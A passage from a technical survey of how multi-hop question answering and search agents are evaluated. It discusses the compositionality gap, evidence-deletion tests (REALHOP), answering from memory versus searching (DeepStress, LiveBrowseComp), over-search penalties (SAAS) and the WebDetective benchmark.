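The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300. This meaningless text let the models do more computation before they answered, and it raised Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop score from 46% to 60%. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning directly and instead discarded responses that showed any, so a small part of Gemini's score may come from hidden reasoning.

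Claude Opus 4.5, a related model, had a much smaller compositionality gap when it could write out its steps before answering. It answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, so it knew nearly all the facts. When it had to answer immediately, it did worse than Opus 4, which implies a gap of about 70% or more on two-hop questions. When it could reason first about the same facts, it got more than 95% right at every number of hops, so the gap was at most about 5%.

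In 2025, Khandelwal and Pavlick found a smaller effect when they compared models trained to reason at length with ordinary models of the same generation. The gap was 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini against 49% for GPT-4o, and 31% for DeepSeek-R1 against 41% for DeepSeek-V3. However, the models in each pair differ in more than their use of written reasoning, and the researchers limited reasoning to 2,000 tokens. Yu and colleagues avoided the first problem by switching on the reasoning mode of a single model, Qwen3-8B, which fixed 23 of 32 failures at depths 4 to 8. Without that mode, the model had been allowed only one to four sentences.

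Writing out the reasoning steps creates new ways to fail. Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, gave three models questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue along with the evidence, and people checked the reasoning in 2,598 responses. The evidence supported every step in 2,059 responses, but in 145 of those (7%), the reasoning either had the wrong target or did not lead to the answer given. For example, when asked which film's director was born first, *Please Give*'s or *Moonstruck*'s, Qwen3-8B correctly found that *Moonstruck*'s director was born in 1926 and *Please Give*'s in 1960. It concluded that *Moonstruck*'s director was born first, but then answered *Please Give*.

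When a model answers at once, a large compositionality gap mainly reflects the difficulty of using one recalled fact to look up another inside the network. If the model writes out its steps first, the gap reflects mistakes in choosing the steps, carrying each result forward and reporting the conclusion. A single figure for how well a model combines facts therefore means little unless the researchers say whether the model wrote out its steps.

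### The gap in a search agent

A search agent can look facts up, so a right answer to a sub-question shows that the agent can find the fact when asked for it directly, not that the model remembers it. To answer the whole question, the agent also has to work out which facts to look for. To measure a direct equivalent of the compositionality gap, researchers would run the same agent on each sub-question separately and then on the whole question. Failures on the whole question would then include bad plans and bad queries as well as bad reasoning about the results.

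Researchers more often sort an agent's wrong answers by whether it had found the evidence. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) examined six agents and found that missing evidence was the more common problem in five of them. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for multi-hop questions about science. On average, 87.3% of wrong answers came after the system had retrieved the evidence for the final answer. The figure falls to 58.6% when the researchers require evidence for every hop, because a system can have the final passage and still lack an earlier one that it needs. The share of errors attributed to missing evidence therefore depends on what counts as having found it, as well as on how hard it is to find.

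Giving a strong model the evidence can remove nearly all its failures. In *CMASS* (2026), the model Sol missed 34 questions when it had to search. Given the relevant documents and no search tool, it answered 32 of the 34 correctly. Its searches may have failed to find those documents, or it may have found some of them among many irrelevant ones and overlooked them.

An agent can miss evidence because it loses track of the question's parts. The agent in *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) keeps a written list of unresolved sub-questions, much as self-ask writes out its follow-up questions, and answers only when none remain open. On MuSiQue, this cut the number of wrong answers that lacked a needed passage from 382 to 234 with one search engine and from 383 to 274 with another. The search engines and the collection stayed the same, so the agent could have found many of the missing passages without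 the list if it had kept searching for them.

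## REALHOP: removing the evidence for one step

The compositionality gap counts questions that a model gets wrong even though it can answer every step. In September 2026, Tao and colleagues looked instead for questions that a model gets right without the evidence for one step. They gave three current models each question with all its passages, deleted the evidence for one step, and asked again. They also used a method they call REALHOP to rebuild questions so that models would need the evidence for every step.

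### The deletion test

The question "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" has two steps, each with a supporting passage. In a deletion test, the model answers once with every passage, once without the one on the first president, Sam Nujoma, and once without the one on his successor, Hifikepunye Pohamba. If the model still answers "Pohamba" after a deletion, it did not need the missing passage.

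On MuSiQue, Tao and colleagues deleted one whole supporting paragraph at a time. On HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, they deleted only the supporting sentences from one article. The rest of the paragraph stayed and may have held clues. A second language model judged the answers, so unusual wording mattered less than it would under exact-match scoring.

The behavioral necessity rate (BNR) is the share of deletions that prevent a right answer, among questions the model answered correctly with all the passages. Let $F_i$ be 1 if the model got question $i$ right with everything, and $n$ the number of such questions. Let $H_i$ be the steps of question $i$, and let $D_{ih}$ be 1 if the model was still right without the evidence for step $h$. Then

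$$\mathrm{BNR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\,F_i=1}\;\frac{1}{|H_i|}\sum_{h\in H_i}\left(1-D_{ih}\right).$$

Here is an invented example with four questions.

| Question | Steps | With all passages | Deletions that prevent a right answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | Right | 2 of 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | Right | 1 of 2 | 0.5 |
| C | 4 | Right | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| D | 3 | Wrong | Not counted | – |

The rate is the average of the three shares, or 58%. Pooling the eight deletions would give 50%, because question C would count twice as much as A or B.

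A model may also change its answer simply because the text has changed, so the researchers deleted unrelated text of similar length as a control. On MuSiQue, the models kept 73% to 76% of their right answers when a supporting paragraph was deleted and about 97% when unrelated text was deleted. Most of the loss therefore comes from the missing evidence, but around three percentage points would probably have happened anyway.

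### Current models on five datasets

Tao and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on 790 questions from MuSiQue and 300 from each of four other datasets. The table gives averages over the three models, in percent.

| Dataset | Necessity rate | Accuracy with all passages | Accuracy without unrelated text | Accuracy without evidence for one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
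| MuSiQue | 27.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 | 65.4 |
| HotpotQA | 16.6 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 69.7 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 17.0 | 88.6 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| FalseCoTQA | 43.5 | 63.8 | 59.9 | 36.3 |
| Plausible Distractors | 48.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 44.8 |

Current models get more than 80% right on all three standard datasets when given the passages. The best model in MuSiQue's original tests had a token F1 of 49.8. The first figure is judged accuracy, not token F1, but that difference is unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

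The necessity rates are low and vary little between models. On MuSiQue they range from 25.2% for Gemini to 28.9% for DeepSeek. MuSiQue's higher average is consistent with its design, which aimed to filter out shortcuts, but models still answer correctly after nearly three-quarters of deletions.

The shortcuts that researchers found in HotpotQA in 2019 can't fully explain necessity rates this low. A reader who skips the first step of a two-hop bridge question still needs the passage that states the answer. Deleting that passage should make the reader fail, which would give a necessity rate of 50%. Of the 790 MuSiQue questions, 430 have two hops, 244 have three and 116 have four, so a model that always needed only the final passage would have a rate of about 41%. The observed rate was 27.4%, so on at least roughly a quarter of the questions, the models gave the right answer without the passage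 meant to supply it.

The last two datasets in the table add false chains of evidence that lead to wrong answers. In Plausible Distractors, Bhuiya and colleagues created these chains by changing a detail of a HotpotQA question and having GPT-4 write paragraphs to fit the changed question. One original question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs played their home games. In the false paragraphs, the team played its playoff games at Maple Leaf Arena, which holds 4,500.

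Such paragraphs have little effect on the current models when the real evidence is present, and the models score 87.8%. When part of that evidence is missing, they lose almost half their correct answers. FalseCoTQA, tested in a version built on MuSiQue, is much harder for the models but has a slightly lower necessity rate. Making a dataset harder therefore doesn't necessarily make it a better test of whether models need every step.

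### Why a right answer can survive

A model that answers the Namibia question without the passage about Nujoma may remember that he was the first president, then read in another passage who succeeded him. It has still taken both steps, the first from memory. A low necessity rate is therefore good evidence that models don't need all the supplied passages, but weak evidence that they can't combine facts.

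*Hi-Q* (Kim, Park and Han, 2026) tested how much models remember by asking them questions without any passages. GPT-4o-mini answered 13.1% of MuSiQue, 23.1% of 2WikiMultihopQA and 29.4% of HotpotQA questions correctly by exact match. GPT-5 scored 25.0% on MuSiQue. When GPT-5 wrote search queries, it often filled in bridge entities that no search had returned. These scores may understate how many answers memory can explain when only one step's evidence is removed, because recalling one missing fact is easier than recalling everything a question needs.

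Memory also makes the necessity rate depend on the model. A model that has memorized more facts can fill in more of the missing evidence, so the rate for the same questions may fall as models improve. The audit measured the rate for three models, which did not include the strongest ones in the study.

Other answers may stay correct because the remaining passages are enough, or because the model guesses. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that leading models of the time answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the passages didn't contain enough information. They think memory explains most of this, but some correct answers remained after they excluded questions that the models could answer without passages. Some of the remaining questions were yes/no or offered two choices. In others, the model filled a small gap by inference. For example, one question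 asks who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The passages say that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse and that *Mickey's Safari* is a video game, but the model has to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series.

Sometimes the evidence was incomplete to begin with. Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge whether the supplied passages contained enough information to answer each of 500 sampled MuSiQue questions, and it judged them insufficient for 55.4%. It was right on about 93% of a separate set of 115 hand-labelled cases, so its errors can't explain most of the "insufficient" judgements unless it did much worse on MuSiQue. A model that answers correctly from passages that lack a needed fact is already answering without that fact, so deleting the paragraph that should have contained it may not change the answer.

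The prompt matters too. Tao and colleagues told the models to give only the answer and did not invite them to decline. Models can learn to decline. In *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) trained a 3B model that declined in 93.4% of cases with too little evidence, while a version trained only to answer never declined. The necessity rate counts declining as a failure to answer correctly, so inviting models to decline would probably raise it even with the same questions.

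### Rebuilding the questions

The rebuilding method is meant to keep models from answering from memory or by making easy guesses. It uses language models to write new evidence into the original passages in three ways.

1. It replaces the names in the question and its evidence with invented ones. In the researchers' example, Alan Reed becomes Evan Hale, and the manuscript *River Notes* becomes *Winter Letters*. A model can't remember the answer because the answer is a new name.
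2. It splits some relations into two facts. The text need not say outright that *Winter Letters* is on show at Harbor Museum. One sentence can give the manuscript's entry number in an exhibition catalogue, and another can give the museum for that entry.
3. It adds complete paths to wrong answers. Evan's son wrote *Winter Letters*, on show at Harbor Museum, while his nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, on show at West Museum. A model that looks only for a manuscript in a museum now has two candidates, and must check who is the son.

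Automated checks confirmed that the planned facts appeared in the text, and a language model looked for ambiguities and unintended correct answers. Human annotators then reviewed 100 of the finished questions and accepted 98. The other two each had a pronoun that referred to the wrong person.

On the 790 rebuilt MuSiQue questions, the average necessity rate rose from 27.4% to 94.4%. Accuracy with all passages fell but stayed between 68.5% and 83.5%, so the models could still answer most questions. Among questions that a model answered correctly in both versions, the necessity rate rose by 67 to 70 percentage points, depending on the model, so the increase isn't a result of measuring the rate on a different set of questions.

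The gap between the best and worst of the three models grew from 2.6 to 15.0 points. Between 64% and 70% of the wrong answers exactly matched the end of a planned false path. Much of the wider gap may therefore reflect how carefully each model distinguishes similar relations, such as son and nephew, rather than how well it links one fact to the next.

### What each change contributed

To separate the effects, Tao and colleagues tested partly rebuilt versions of 73 questions, after dropping seven of the original 80 for faulty wording or reference answers. They used two kinds of false path. A strict path departs from the question only at the step under test, while a flexible path may depart at a later step. The table gives averages in percent. The six earlier models include GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1.

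| Version | Accuracy, six earlier models | Accuracy, three current models | Necessity rate, current models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MuSiQue | 65.5 | 94.9 | 23.3 |
| Invented names and split relations | 58.8 | 93.0 | 57.9 |
| The same, with flexible false paths | 34.2 | 89.8 | 85.2 |
| The same, with strict false paths | 25.3 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| The same, with both kinds | 19.5 | 82.8 | 91.3 |

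Invented names and split relations account for about half of the rise in the necessity rate, while accuracy for the current models barely changes. The names probably matter more than the splits, because the test deletes a whole paragraph, which usually removes both halves of a split relation, so it doesn't check whether a model needs each half. If the names are responsible, memory explains much of the original low rate.

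Without false paths, the models still gave the right answer after 42% of deletions. These answers can't have come from memory, so the models must have inferred them from the remaining text or guessed. For example, if only one manuscript in the passages is in a museum, a model can name the museum without evidence of who wrote the manuscript.

False paths remove most of these opportunities, but they also push the model towards a wrong answer. If the sentence about Evan's son is missing, the path through his nephew may be the only complete one left, and a model that would otherwise have guessed correctly may follow it. The 94.4% rate therefore reflects both how much the model needs the evidence and how much the false path misleads it.

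The approach also works on FRAMES, a dataset of questions linked to Wikipedia articles. On 81 of its questions, the three models scored about 98%, with necessity rates of 7% to 8%. After rebuilding, the necessity rates rose to about 89%. FRAMES doesn't label its steps, so a language model had to infer them, and the original rates may be low partly because some of the inferred steps were never required.

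The researchers also placed new chains of facts in documents from LongBench v2, a test of reading long texts. Sixteen models answered the original questions and the new ones in the same multiple-choice format. The gap between the best and worst models was 13.9 points on the original questions and 59.2 points on the new ones, where scores ranged from 35.2% for Qwen 3.7 Max to 94.4% for Claude Opus 5.

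### Invented names and real searches

Invented names make the test cleaner but less realistic. People rarely ask about places and manuscripts that don't exist, and a model that uses what it already knows is often more helpful. The small loss of accuracy in the second row of the table suggests that invented names don't make reading much harder. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly, using 1,200 multi-hop questions in two versions, one with real names and one with invented ones, and documents matched sentence by sentence across the versions.

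Without documents, six models had an average F1 of roughly 20 on the real version and almost zero on the invented one. With the needed documents and distractors supplied, they did as well or better with invented names. (By contrast, *CofCA* reports that GPT-4's exact-match score fell from 69.9% on Wikipedia-based datasets to 53.1% on passages with altered facts, but the questions were different too.)

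The search system that Gu and colleagues used found fewer of the needed documents when the names were invented, so invented names can make a search agent look worse at finding evidence than it would be on real questions. Compared with answering without documents, GPT-5-mini's advantage on real names over invented ones was 4.0 points larger with one-shot retrieval and 5.2 points smaller when the model alternated between reasoning and searching.

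Tao and colleagues supplied all the passages, so their study doesn't test search. Repeating the deletion test with a search agent would be difficult, because many Wikipedia pages may state the same fact. Deleting one page about Nujoma would leave others that identify him as Namibia's first president, and the agent could find one of them. The researchers would have to remove every copy of the fact, and even then the agent's language model might have memorized it in training.

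The low necessity rates still affect how to interpret search agents' scores. If a model can often answer a MuSiQue question without one of its supporting paragraphs, an agent built on that model can fail to find the paragraph and still answer correctly. The three models in the audit have probably memorized far more than the 7B models in most search-agent studies, so this is likely to matter most for agents built on large models.

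## DeepStress and LiveBrowseComp: answering from memory instead of searching

A search agent can answer from memory instead of searching, just as a model can use its memory in place of a missing passage. An agent that has memorized the answer to a single-hop question doesn't need to search, and one that has memorized the bridge entity in a two-hop question can skip the first search.

Either way, the score rises even though the agent is no better at searching. Suppose an agent finds any fact it searches for 60% of the time, so it should get 36% of two-hop questions right. If it also remembers the bridge entity for half the questions, its expected score is 48%. A reader could easily mistake the extra 12 points for better multi-step searching.

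### A search engine that returns false documents

To see how much agents rely on memory, *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaces the search engine with a simulator. Each time an agent searches, a language model responds to the query with one document of about a paragraph. The researchers set the probability that the document is true. The simulator bases true documents on the dataset's supporting passages and, for false ones, tells the language model to introduce severe factual errors. It can also return irrelevant documents or attribute documents to disreputable websites.

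They tested 12 systems on 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, allowing up to 100 searches per question. BrowseComp, released in 2025, has 1,266 questions whose short answers are easy to check but hard to find, because each question identifies its target only through several interlinked clues. BrowseComp-Plus combines a subset of these questions with a fixed collection of documents to search.

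When every document was false, the systems still answered an average of 33.75% of HotpotQA questions correctly, but only 0.33% of BrowseComp-Plus questions. The averages were almost the same with irrelevant documents, at 35.02% and 0.38%. The researchers also ran the systems without a search tool. The table gives the percentage of HotpotQA questions each system got right, according to a model judge. The last column is estimated by doubling each system's score on the two datasets combined, so it may be slightly too high.

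| System | No search | Every document false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 61.0 | 58 |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 65.5 | 61 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 68.5 | 48 |
| GPT-5-nano, low effort | 53.5 | 46 |
| GPT-5-nano, medium effort | 56.0 | 48 |
| GPT-5-nano, high effort | 54.5 | 45 |
| ASearcher (7B) | 33.0 | 23 |
| Search-R1 (7B) | 32.0 | 21 |
| AutoRefine (3B) | 25.0 | 13 |
| SpiqaDR (3B) | 21.0 | 10 |
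| DR-Tulu (8B) | 18.5 | 22 |
| DR-Tulu, reasoning switched off | – | 15 |

At medium effort, GPT-5-mini did almost as well with false documents as with none, so it must often have relied on its memory rather than the documents. At high effort, it used up its 100 searches without answering on 63.5% of all questions. Search-R1 was more easily misled, answering 89.5% of all questions wrongly and never declining to answer.

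Some of the right answers were probably guesses. The difficulty and type breakdowns imply that 44 of the 200 HotpotQA questions were comparison questions, which often offer only two choices. Without search, Search-R1 correctly answered 32 of the 44 comparison questions and 32 of the 156 bridge questions.

The sample is also easier than the usual test set. Only 34 of the 200 questions carry HotpotQA's "hard" label, whereas Yang and colleagues kept easier questions out of the development and test sets. Most of the sample must therefore come from the training set, and Search-R1 may have been trained on some of these questions. Without search, GPT-5-mini at medium effort still answered 61.8% of the 34 hard questions correctly, and Search-R1 answered 26.5%. Both figures are high enough to matter, even with margins of error of about 15 points.

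### Why the baseline should use the same agent

Rousseau and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses HotpotQA to evaluate search agents should also report a baseline without search. I think this is right, and that the baseline should come from the trained agent. The direct-answer baseline in *Search-R1* comes from the untrained starting model, so it doesn't reflect anything the agent learned in training.

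*SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of questions an agent could answer without search rose from 12.7% at training step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. Some of the rise may come from learning the expected answer format, but a baseline taken before training would miss the whole rise.

### BrowseComp is not beyond every model's memory

BrowseComp-Plus seems to prevent models from answering from memory, since no system tested in *DeepStress* answered more than 2% of its questions correctly without search. Rousseau and colleagues say the benchmark's documents are too recent for current models to know. However, they tested only fairly small models.

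*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports much higher scores for larger models. Without tools and with four attempts per question, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly at least once, and DeepSeek V4 Pro 20.4%. On BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese counterpart, Kimi K2.6 reached 62.0%.

Counting the best of four attempts is generous, since MiniMax's average score per attempt could be as low as 11% if it got each of those questions right only once. But an agent with a search engine can check several guesses, and checking a BrowseComp answer is much easier than finding it.

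The researchers then gave six models a search engine but removed every document that supported the right answer. The models' average score fell from 26.1% without search to 6.2% with it. The researchers conclude that agents mainly use search to confirm guesses. They also found that more than half of the agents' queries relied on information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning.

The fall may also be due to a difference in the prompts. Models were instructed to commit to their best guess when they had no tools, but the default instructions with search were to avoid unsupported speculation. A cautious agent may drop a correct guess when it finds no support for it, even if it searches well.

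### Questions about the last 90 days

To test how well models search when they can't rely on memory, the same researchers built a new set of 335 questions. They started from dated records of news events, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes, kept facts from the previous 90 days, and removed widely reported events, which models might learn about through updates. Professional annotators then wrote questions with several clues, at least one of which depended on a recent fact.

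The answer can be old. One question describes a software flaw disclosed in 2026, then asks for the year of a similar flaw in an email marketing tool. The answer is 2020, but the question describes the older flaw partly by comparing its severity score with the new flaw's.

A separate team checked that each answer was correct and looked for older pages that could replace the recent evidence. They dropped a question if older pages were enough to answer it, or if any of three people could solve it within 30 minutes.

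Without tools, all the models scored below 2% on the new questions. With search, they scored much lower than on BrowseComp. The table shows seven of the 11 models, with percentages averaged over four attempts.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
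| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |

The new questions do not seem harder for people, who solved 31% of them and 30% of BrowseComp questions. This supports the view that scores fell because the models could no longer rely on memory. But the drops don't closely match how much each model could answer from memory. Kimi K2.5 answered only 19.7% of BrowseComp-Plus questions without tools, compared with 44.5% for MiniMax, yet its score fell by 30.1 points, almost as much as MiniMax's. Recent, obscure pages may also be harder to find with the agents' search tool.

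The researchers say BrowseComp rankings no longer reliably predict performance on the new questions. Most of the change in ranking comes from one model, DeepSeek V3.2, which rose from last place to sixth. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.77 with all 11 models and 0.92 without DeepSeek V3.2. BrowseComp exaggerates how well these models search, but it ranks most of them in roughly the same order as the new questions do.

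### Ways to take memory out of the score

The simplest way to correct for answers from memory is to subtract a model's score without search from its score with search. On BrowseComp, with four attempts, MiniMax M2.5 scored 73.0% with tools and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 69.8%. Their scores without tools were 28.5 and 49.4 points lower, respectively, so DeepSeek benefited far more from searching.

Subtraction is unfair to a model that knows a lot, because it has fewer questions left to gain. If $M$ is the score without search and $S$ the score with it, a fairer measure is

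$$\frac{S-M}{100-M},$$

which gives 51% for MiniMax and 62% for DeepSeek. This assumes that searching never makes a model lose an answer it already knew. Both measures also miss partial knowledge. An agent that remembers only the bridge entity fails without search, so it gets full credit for searching when it then looks up the second fact.

Another remedy is to drop the questions that an agent answers without searching. In *Think Big, Search Small*, Cai, Zhao and Li (2026) removed 256 of 4,125 questions this way. Of these, 182 came from PopQA, the only single-hop set they used, so this remedy can change the balance between single-hop and multi-hop questions.

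It also leaves most of the problem unsolved, because an agent may search for something it already knows. On the remaining 3,869 questions, DeepSeek still scored 36.65% exact match without retrieval, while Qwen3-32B scored 18.58%. A single DeepSeek V4 Flash agent with search scored 37.24%. If the two DeepSeek figures come from the same version of the model and use the same kind of average, searching added less than one percentage point.

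Researchers can filter more strictly by using a different model. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 400 questions that Qwen2.5-72B had failed, and told them to use no remembered knowledge beyond common sense. The scores are therefore not comparable with those in the agents' original papers. Models also tend to fail questions whose reference answers are wrong, so this filter probably raises the share of faulty questions. A question that Qwen2.5-72B failed may still be easy for another model to answer from memory.

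Using recent facts, as *LiveBrowseComp* does, largely avoids these problems, but only until later models train on text from those 90 days. Researchers will therefore have to keep paying people to write and check new questions. Scores from different editions won't be directly comparable, and agents tested later on the same questions may find different web pages. Invented entities, as in REALHOP, don't go out of date, but they are less realistic, and researchers have to supply the documents.

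### The case for using memory

A good argument against removing memory from the test is that users want correct answers. An agent that already knows who Namibia's first president was should usually just say so. Memory can also protect an agent from bad sources. Rousseau and colleagues accept that answering correctly despite false documents may show robustness, though it may also mean that the model saw the test data in training.

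Needless searches also cost time and money. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) defines over-searching as continuing to search after the point at which the model has the correct result. It measures efficiency in tokens per correct answer, and this cost keeps rising with more searches because the extra searches bring few extra right answers. Rousseau and colleagues use the same measure, with each search counting as 500 tokens and each token of input as a quarter of a token:

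$$\frac{\sum_i \left(g_i + 0.25x_i + 500s_i\right)}{\text{number of correct answers}},$$

where $g_i$ is the number of tokens the agent writes on question $i$, $x_i$ the number it reads, and $s_i$ the number of searches. With reliable documents, GPT-5-mini used about 2,400 tokens per correct answer at low effort, 11,000 at medium and 54,300 at high. Its accuracy over both datasets was 71.0%, 81.0% and 63.2%. High effort did worst largely because the agent ran out of searches on 32% of questions.

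*One Policy, Any Budget* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead counts correct answers per search, on the grounds that a search call is orders of magnitude more expensive than the equivalent model text. On HotpotQA, the paper's agent, built on Llama 3.1 8B, gave 0.378 correct answers per search with 40.2% accuracy, compared with 0.236 and 36.4% for Search-R1. These figures imply that the paper's agent searched about 1.06 times per question and Search-R1 about 1.54 times.

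This is a real saving for users. But an agent that averages barely one search on two-hop questions may be recalling bridge entities or taking shortcuts, so a high number of correct answers per search is poor evidence of skill at multi-step searching. Remembered facts can also be out of date, and an answer without a source is harder for users to check. An agent may therefore need two scores, one for how often it answers correctly using both memory and search, and one for how well it finds facts that aren't in its memory.

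### Single-hop questions as a test of over-searching

Needless searching is easier to see on single-hop questions, because an agent needs no search if it knows the answer and should usually need only one good search if it doesn't. On a multi-hop question, the number of searches needed depends on which facts the agent already knows and whether one search returns several of the others.

Tang and colleagues measured how often an agent searched on questions it could answer without searching. They trained a 7B model with reinforcement learning, rewarding only the quality of its final answer. On all seven usual test sets, the trained agent searched on every question it could have answered from memory. For Search-R1, the average rate was 82.8%. This kind of reward gives an agent no reason to skip a search, since searching is not penalized and might help.

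With a fixed penalty for every search, the agent began to skip searches it needed, and its training collapsed at around step 250. SAAS instead adjusts the penalty to what the agent can currently answer from memory. For each training question, the agent makes four attempts with search and four without.

- If at least two attempts without search succeed, each search costs 0.05 of the reward.
- If none succeeds without search but at least one does with it, the agent pays only for searches beyond the fewest it used in a correct attempt.
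- In all other cases, searching is free.

The penalty applies only to attempts with fully correct answers, so the agent can't gain by giving a quick wrong answer. It also starts only after the agent's performance has stopped improving, when it has already learned to search.

With SAAS, the 7B agent searched on 45.9% of the questions it could answer from memory, down from 100%. The table compares SAAS with training on the answer reward alone for three models. Accuracy is the percentage of answers that a model judge accepted, and each test set counts equally in the averages.

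| Model and questions | Searches, answer reward | Searches, SAAS | Accuracy, answer reward | Accuracy, SAAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, single-hop | 1.88 | 0.80 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, multi-hop | 2.54 | 1.36 | 40.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, single-hop | 2.33 | 0.77 | 56.7 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multi-hop | 3.40 | 1.12 | 45.2 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, single-hop | 1.68 | 0.93 | 57.8 | 57.4 |
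| Qwen3-4B, multi-hop | 2.61 | 1.49 | 50.4 | 49.3 |

The 7B agent made two-thirds fewer searches on single-hop questions and lost only 0.3 points of accuracy, so most of those searches had been unnecessary. A similar cut lowered its accuracy by 2.3 points on multi-hop questions, with a 4.0-point drop on HotpotQA. The 3B agent showed the opposite pattern, losing 1.4 points on single-hop questions and 0.2 on multi-hop ones, so the difference may come from the particular model or training run rather than from the type of question.

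The single-hop sets also show whether an agent searches more when it knows less. Without search, the untrained 7B model gets 55.7% of TriviaQA questions right but only 16.9% of PopQA questions, which are often about obscure subjects. The agent trained on the answer reward searched about equally often on both, 2.26 times per question on TriviaQA and 2.40 on PopQA. With SAAS, it searched 0.56 times per question on TriviaQA and 1.01 on PopQA, which fits its knowledge of each set much better.

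On the multi-hop set 2WikiMultihopQA, the same SAAS agent averaged only 1.18 searches and still got 45.9% right, so it probably relied on memory, guesses or a single lucky search for many of its answers.

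## WebDetective: telling failed searches from failed use of evidence

A final score shows how many questions an agent got wrong, but not where each attempt failed. An agent can fail the question "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" in at least six ways:

- It makes a wrong plan, for example by looking up the first prime minister.
- It never finds a page that names the first president.
- It finds the page but overlooks the bridge entity, Sam Nujoma.
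- It searches for Nujoma but never finds a page that names his successor.
- It reads both pages and still gives a wrong name.
- It lacks some of the evidence and guesses when it should have declined to answer.

These failures need different remedies, since a better search engine may help an agent that can't find a page but not one that misreads it. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* divides missing passages into "unreachable" ones, which no query would have returned, and "unasked" ones, which the agent could have found with a query it never wrote. Finding one query that returns a passage proves it was reachable, but trying a few that fail doesn't prove it was unreachable.

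The length of an attempt gives a rough clue to what went wrong. On the four-hop questions that You and colleagues designed to be solved in a fixed order of steps, GPT-5 took an average of 4.5 steps when it was right and 8.3 when it was wrong. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.2 steps when it was right and 2.8 when it was wrong. GPT-5 seems to have searched aimlessly when it failed, while DeepSeek-R1 seems to have stopped too early.

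WebDetective is a set of 200 questions designed to distinguish failures to find evidence from failures to use it. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) used it to test 25 models in *Demystifying Deep Search*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICLR.

### Three ways to phrase a multi-hop question

Song and colleagues argue that most multi-hop questions give away too much. They show this with three questions that have the same answer, Graham Cornes, the father of the Australian footballer Kane Cornes.

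| Type of question | Example | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Spells out the path | Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes? | Look up each relation in turn |
| Describes the target | Which former footballer presents on radio station 5AA and is at least 20 years older than his wife, a Labor candidate in 2007? | Find the one person who fits every clue |
| Gives no hints | Who is the father of Kane Cornes? | Work out which connections lead to the answer |

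The Namibia question spells out its path, like most of MuSiQue, and BrowseComp's questions describe their targets. HotpotQA has both kinds.

A question without hints tests planning in a way that the others don't, because its wording doesn't give the agent a list of searches. If the question mentions only "the father" instead of "the stepmother of the brother", the agent has to decide for itself that a brother's family might be worth looking into.

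### A Wikipedia with the direct answer removed

In the ordinary Wikipedia, "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" is a single-hop question. To make it multi-hop without rewording it, the researchers removed the direct link between Kane and Graham Cornes, then had a program find the shortest remaining path through Wikipedia's hyperlinks. That path runs from Kane to his brother Chad, then to Chad's stepmother Nicole, and then to her husband, Graham.

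The researchers then hid each name on the path on every page except the one before it. Chad's name appears only on Kane's page, Nicole's only on Chad's, and Graham's only on Nicole's. An agent that never opened Chad's page can't have read Nicole's name, so a log of the pages it opened shows how far along the path it got.

Many paths between two pages have nothing to do with the question. The researchers therefore tested each question on a language model, Qwen3-235B, and kept it only if the model failed without evidence, succeeded with all the evidence, and failed whenever one piece was missing. Two researchers then reviewed about 450 of the surviving questions and kept 200, of which 55% have two hops, 31% have three and 14% have more.

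### Scores for evidence, its use and declining

An agent has complete evidence for a question if it has every fact on the path, whether it opened the right page or already knew the fact. To test what the model already knows, the researchers ask it to complete a short sentence about each fact it didn't look up, such as who Kane Cornes's brother is.

Let $S$ be the number of questions for which the agent has complete evidence and $I$ the number for which it doesn't. Let $A$ be the number it tries to answer and $N$ the number it declines. If $C$ is the number it answers correctly with complete evidence, and $D$ the number it declines with incomplete evidence, the two main scores are

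$$F_{\text{use}} = \frac{2C}{S + A}, \qquad F_{\text{decline}} = \frac{2D}{I + N}.$$

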